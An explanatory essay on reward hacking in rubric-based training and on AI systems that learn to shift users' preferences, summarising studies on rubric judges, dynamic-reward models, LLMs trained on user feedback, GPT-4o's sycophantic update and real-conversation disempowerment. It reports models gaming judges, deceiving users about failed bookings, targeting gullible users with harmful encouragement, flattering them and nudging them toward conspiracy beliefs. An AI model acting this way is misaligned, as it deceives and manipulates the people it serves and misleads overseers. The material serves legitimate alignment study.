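Two 2026 studies examined this for rubric rewards, in which a language model judges an answer against a written list of criteria. The list is explicit, but the judge is a learned model that makes errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as its judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade answers to medical questions from a separate benchmark. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge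 fell about 22 points from its peak.

Their remedy leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model can't always exploit the same criterion. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score by up to 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions. The peak scores rose much less, from 31.2% to 31.5% on the medical questions and from 67.5% to 69.8% on the science questions, so a developer who already stops training at the right time would gain less from the remedy.

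In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
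|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the late improvement was therefore false. In a typical error, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't require a judge. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint.

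A signal tied to the rubric doesn't measure qualities the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Stale or exploited

Human ratings may also fall because people's preferences have changed. The learned reward was once right but is now stale, so the policy still gives people what they used to want. An exploited reward, by contrast, was always wrong about some answers, which were rare until training made them common. In both cases the learned reward stays high while ratings fall.

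The two apps below have almost the same rating today. The stale app was trained with β = 1 and has no farm track to recommend. Its commuter's dislike of tolls has doubled since training, which lowers the toll road to −8. The exploited app is the one trained with β = 1/3 in the earlier table, and its commuter's preferences have not changed. Each developer saved some recommendations from before training and has now asked their app's commuter to rate them again.

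| | Learned reward today | Rating of today's recommendations | Saved recommendations, original rating | Saved recommendations, rating now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | −6.27 | −7.73 | −6.50 | −7.50 |
| Exploited | −5.16 | −7.77 | −6.50 | −6.50 |

The last column distinguishes the two problems. The saved recommendations are fixed, so if their rating falls, the commuter must have changed. If their rating holds steady but the current recommendations do worse than the learned reward predicts, the learned reward is inaccurate for what the policy now recommends. When both problems are present, the drop in the saved recommendations' rating gives a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall is due to drift.

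People can also become stricter overall, which would lower every rating. Asking them to repeat old comparisons avoids this problem, since a stricter rater still picks the same winner. Same-day repeats again show how many reversals to expect by chance.

A second judge that stays fixed throughout training provides a cheaper check. Changed preferences can't affect its scores, so if its scores fall on the same set of questions, the policy's answers must have changed. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yang and colleagues model a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and define reward hacking as the bias growing while the true reward doesn't. They point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose. They acknowledge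 that the errors of the second, stronger judge might change as the policy does.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a clear case of disagreement between fixed judges. Policies trained mostly for harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a held-out reward model penalised them. If the held-out model's score had stayed high while human ratings fell, the cause could have been either drift or an error that both models shared, and only new human ratings of old answers could have shown which.

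An exploited reward and a stale reward need different remedies. For an exploited reward, the developer can keep the old comparisons and add new ones, as Wolf and colleagues did with a gold model whose preferences never changed. For a stale reward, a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop would only keep the policy closer to what people used to want, and the members of an ensemble trained on the old comparisons may all agree on an outdated reward. Asking people the old questions again can show that their preferences have changed but not why, and the policy's own answers may have been part of the cause.

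## When the trained system changes the preferences it learns from

A navigation app that learns from a commuter's reactions can raise its score by finding better roads or by changing the commuter's preferences. Suppose the toll road scores −6, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, and one morning the app plays a long message about the good things that tolls pay for. The message irritates the commuter, which lowers the score by 10 points that morning, but it also permanently lowers b to 0.1. From the next morning, the same drive scores −4.4, although it still takes 20 minutes and costs $4. That is a gain of 1.6 points each morning, so within seven mornings the app more than recovers the 10 points it lost.

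The app can learn to persuade people without being programmed to. If training rewards the total score over a month and the app happens to try the message, the algorithm will make the message more likely, as it would any action followed by high scores. The next round of data then comes from the changed commuter, who hardly minds tolls. The new scores correctly describe how the commuter now feels so, unlike with the farm track, the app hasn't exploited an error in its learned reward.

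### Preferences that the system can move

The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which Micah Carroll and four colleagues introduced in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gives each version θ of a person's preferences its own reward function, R_θ. Its transition probabilities have the form

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, u)

An action can therefore change both the state and θ, which for the commuter is the pair of weights a and b. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in θ along with preferences, because existing reward-learning methods can't reliably separate the three.

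The model doesn't specify which θ to use when scoring a given step. This doesn't matter if one policy is best under every θ the person could end up with. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to seeing them. The table gives the scores of two policies over three steps, starting with Bob in his natural state.

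| Who judges | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob judges every step | 30 | −300 |
| Believing Bob judges every step | −300 | 300 |
| Bob judges each step as he feels at the time | 30 | 100 |

The bottom row is the real-time reward. Over H steps it totals 10H if the system never shows the theories and −100 + 100(H − 1) if it always does. With two steps, never showing them is better, with a total of 20 rather than 0. From three steps on, the best policy is to make Bob a believer and keep him one. Recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement have much the same objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

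Scoring every step by Bob's initial reward is safer if the developers learn that reward from the natural Bob. But if Bob is already a believer when they learn it, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifted back to his natural state, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning the reward every month might not help, because Bob would give the same answers each time if he remained a believer.

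### Why adding θ to the state isn't enough

Bob's ratings depend on his state of mind, θ, so one could make θ part of the state and use a single reward function, R(s, θ, u). The problem then looks like an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve.

But someone still has to choose the value of showing conspiracy theories to the natural Bob. If they choose −100, because that is how he feels at the time, and set the other entries by the same rule, they get the real-time objective again, and the best policy over three or more steps is still to convert him. The believing Bob would rate the same step at 100, but the single reward function can't represent both ratings.

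Carroll and colleagues also prove that maximising any score over whole histories can be written as an ordinary MDP, if the state records the full history and the reward is given at the end. An algorithm can then optimise a score that somebody has already chosen, but the proof doesn't show which score to choose.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives using several small examples. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In another, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Users react better to clickbait at first, but it makes them lose trust in the recommendations. The table gives the best policy under each objective for a natural Bob, an ambitious Derek and a user who still trusts the recommender.

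| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Convert | Leave alone | News until the last step |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert | Push | News |
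| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Privileged | A version the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every version | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in all three examples, and both do so by always choosing the default action. Constrained real-time reward rules out any policy that would make the person's preferences develop differently than they would without the system, so a tutor could not use it to interest a pupil in mathematics.

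Final reward has an advantage in that people often judge better after seeing the results. But it counts only the preferences the person ends up with, even if the system produced them. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF for language models similar to this objective, because people compare responses after reading them. People can therefore prefer a response because it flatters them or hides information.

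Optimizing initial reward can cause lock-in, and the example of Derek shows that it can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek initially rates a poet's life highly, so the best policy under initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10. Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in by using the preferences people would have developed without the assistant. Derek would have kept his ambition in that case, so the result is the same.

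The privileged version might be the person as they would be with full information and no biases. This objective works well if the designer can identify the right version, but somebody has to choose it, and no one can observe a fully informed, unbiased person.

ParetoUD is the most cautious. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. ParetoUD accepts a policy that passes this test only if no other passing policy does better under one of those reward functions without doing worse under another.

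Suppose the app could leave the commuter's b at 0.5 or raise it to 1, and inaction means taking the free road, which scores −7 for either value of b. ParetoUD rules out always recommending the toll road, because the toll road scores −8 when b is 1. ParetoUD would allow a new free road that takes 30 minutes, which scores −6 for either value of b.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes the test, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. Inaction does always pass the first condition, but the second rules it out when the 30-minute road is available. The objection is stronger when preferences conflict as sharply as Bob's, because then only inaction passes.

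### What shorter horizons fix

If a system can gain only by changing people's future ratings, its developers could train it to ignore the future. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible, since a system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a strategy that needs ten. They also find that it leaves the system less time to gain from its influence. The app gains from the toll message if it plans eight mornings ahead, counting the morning of the message, but not if it plans only seven.

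They also prove a partial converse for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than without it, influence is the best policy for any sufficiently long horizon. The toll message meets this condition, since −4.4 is higher than −6.

However, a shorter horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Clickbait is the best choice for a recommender that looks one step ahead, which is one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. But a longer horizon may make it worthwhile to encourage addictive use, which takes time to establish. In one constructed case, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Developers therefore can't assume that shortening or lengthening the horizon makes a system safer.

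### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn from users' ratings, even with very short horizons. Experiments on real users would have been expensive and ethically questionable, so a second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

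In each round, the model being trained talked to simulated users. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the model with a variant of KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned to do |
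|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip or event | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with extreme views |

The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned these behaviours within a few rounds despite its earlier safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

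In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful support to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from the background in the prompt and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. The other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because the model gets the highest total rating by giving each group the responses it rates best.

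This would be hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were of this kind, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users). When made to write out its reasoning before replying, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it made the model look safer on the tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, which is harder to notice.

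The settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who made the risky choice went on to have a good experience. The results therefore show what training can produce but don't measure how often it happens with real users.

Williams and colleagues also call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from changing people's preferences. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation ended after one reply, so the model had no later version of the user to influence. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the model was not much more harmful than with one or two. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow persuasion like the toll message.

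### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Real users' ratings can push a model in a similar direction. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

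OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

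OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should reduce flattery that users come to regret, just as a longer horizon reduces clickbait. But it also gives more weight to later judgements, which the model has had more time to influence.

Later ratings can still reflect new information, as they did in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' chatbot study, though the study's software treats neither the early nor the late rating as the correct one.

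### Signs of influence in real conversations

OpenAI's accounts describe what users approved of but don't address whether the model changed those users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An automated, privacy-preserving system checked whether each conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, substitute the AI's value judgements for the user's own, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

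In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also didn't reliably discourage them.

The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages the AI drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some felt the messages hadn't really come from them. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted ideas, and many acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation. If users rated the AI later, their ratings would penalise it for the messages but probably reward it for the false beliefs, just as final reward favours converting Bob.

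This evidence is observational, so it can't show that the AI caused the beliefs. The researchers could also examine only one conversation at a time, and would have missed any regret that a user felt later and never mentioned.

Randomised experiments provide better evidence that software can change people. Kanwal and Tran cite one involving 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the posts they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. However, neither experiment tested a system that had learned to change people because it was rewarded for doing so.

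### Telling teaching from manipulation

Tutors and therapists are useful only if they change people. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, since even the wording of a question affects the answer. They also note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, for instance by discouraging smoking. They therefore want developers to govern influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

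It is hard to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. These numbers and the transitions are the same as in Bob's case. A rule based only on the mathematics must therefore treat the trainer and the conspiracy theories alike, though many people would approve of the trainer and not the conspiracy theories.

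Kanwal and Tran propose extra conditions that a system must meet while it maximises a person's estimated well-being. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to lasting values. One condition, inner coherence, limits how much these layers conflict over time:

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here D measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do in situation sₜ, and ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. Another condition, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person is at the end with everything that has happened. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and want the person's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence.

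A thoroughly converted Bob could pass both the coherence and the endorsement tests. His wants and values might agree perfectly, and he would approve of his conversion afterwards. Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, because the system has helped to shape the preferences Bob judges by. A cap on how far θ may move would block Bob's conversion, but it would also block the changes made by successful therapy.

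Checking beliefs against the facts is more promising. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, an interaction disempowers people if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A change in behaviour, or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself. This standard would allow an app to display the true toll in large red figures, but not to tell the commuter that the free road takes 49 minutes when it takes 35. The toll message is a harder case, because every sentence in it could be true even if the app selected it only because it makes commuters easier to please.

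People could also say beforehand which changes they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can rate the change from one reward function to another. For example, Diana might welcome becoming someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob might object to becoming a believer.

But people can withdraw such permission. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Alice can't change her mind if the assistant always follows her first instruction, but if it always follows her latest one and its training rewards her satisfaction, it can earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health until she asks for fast food.
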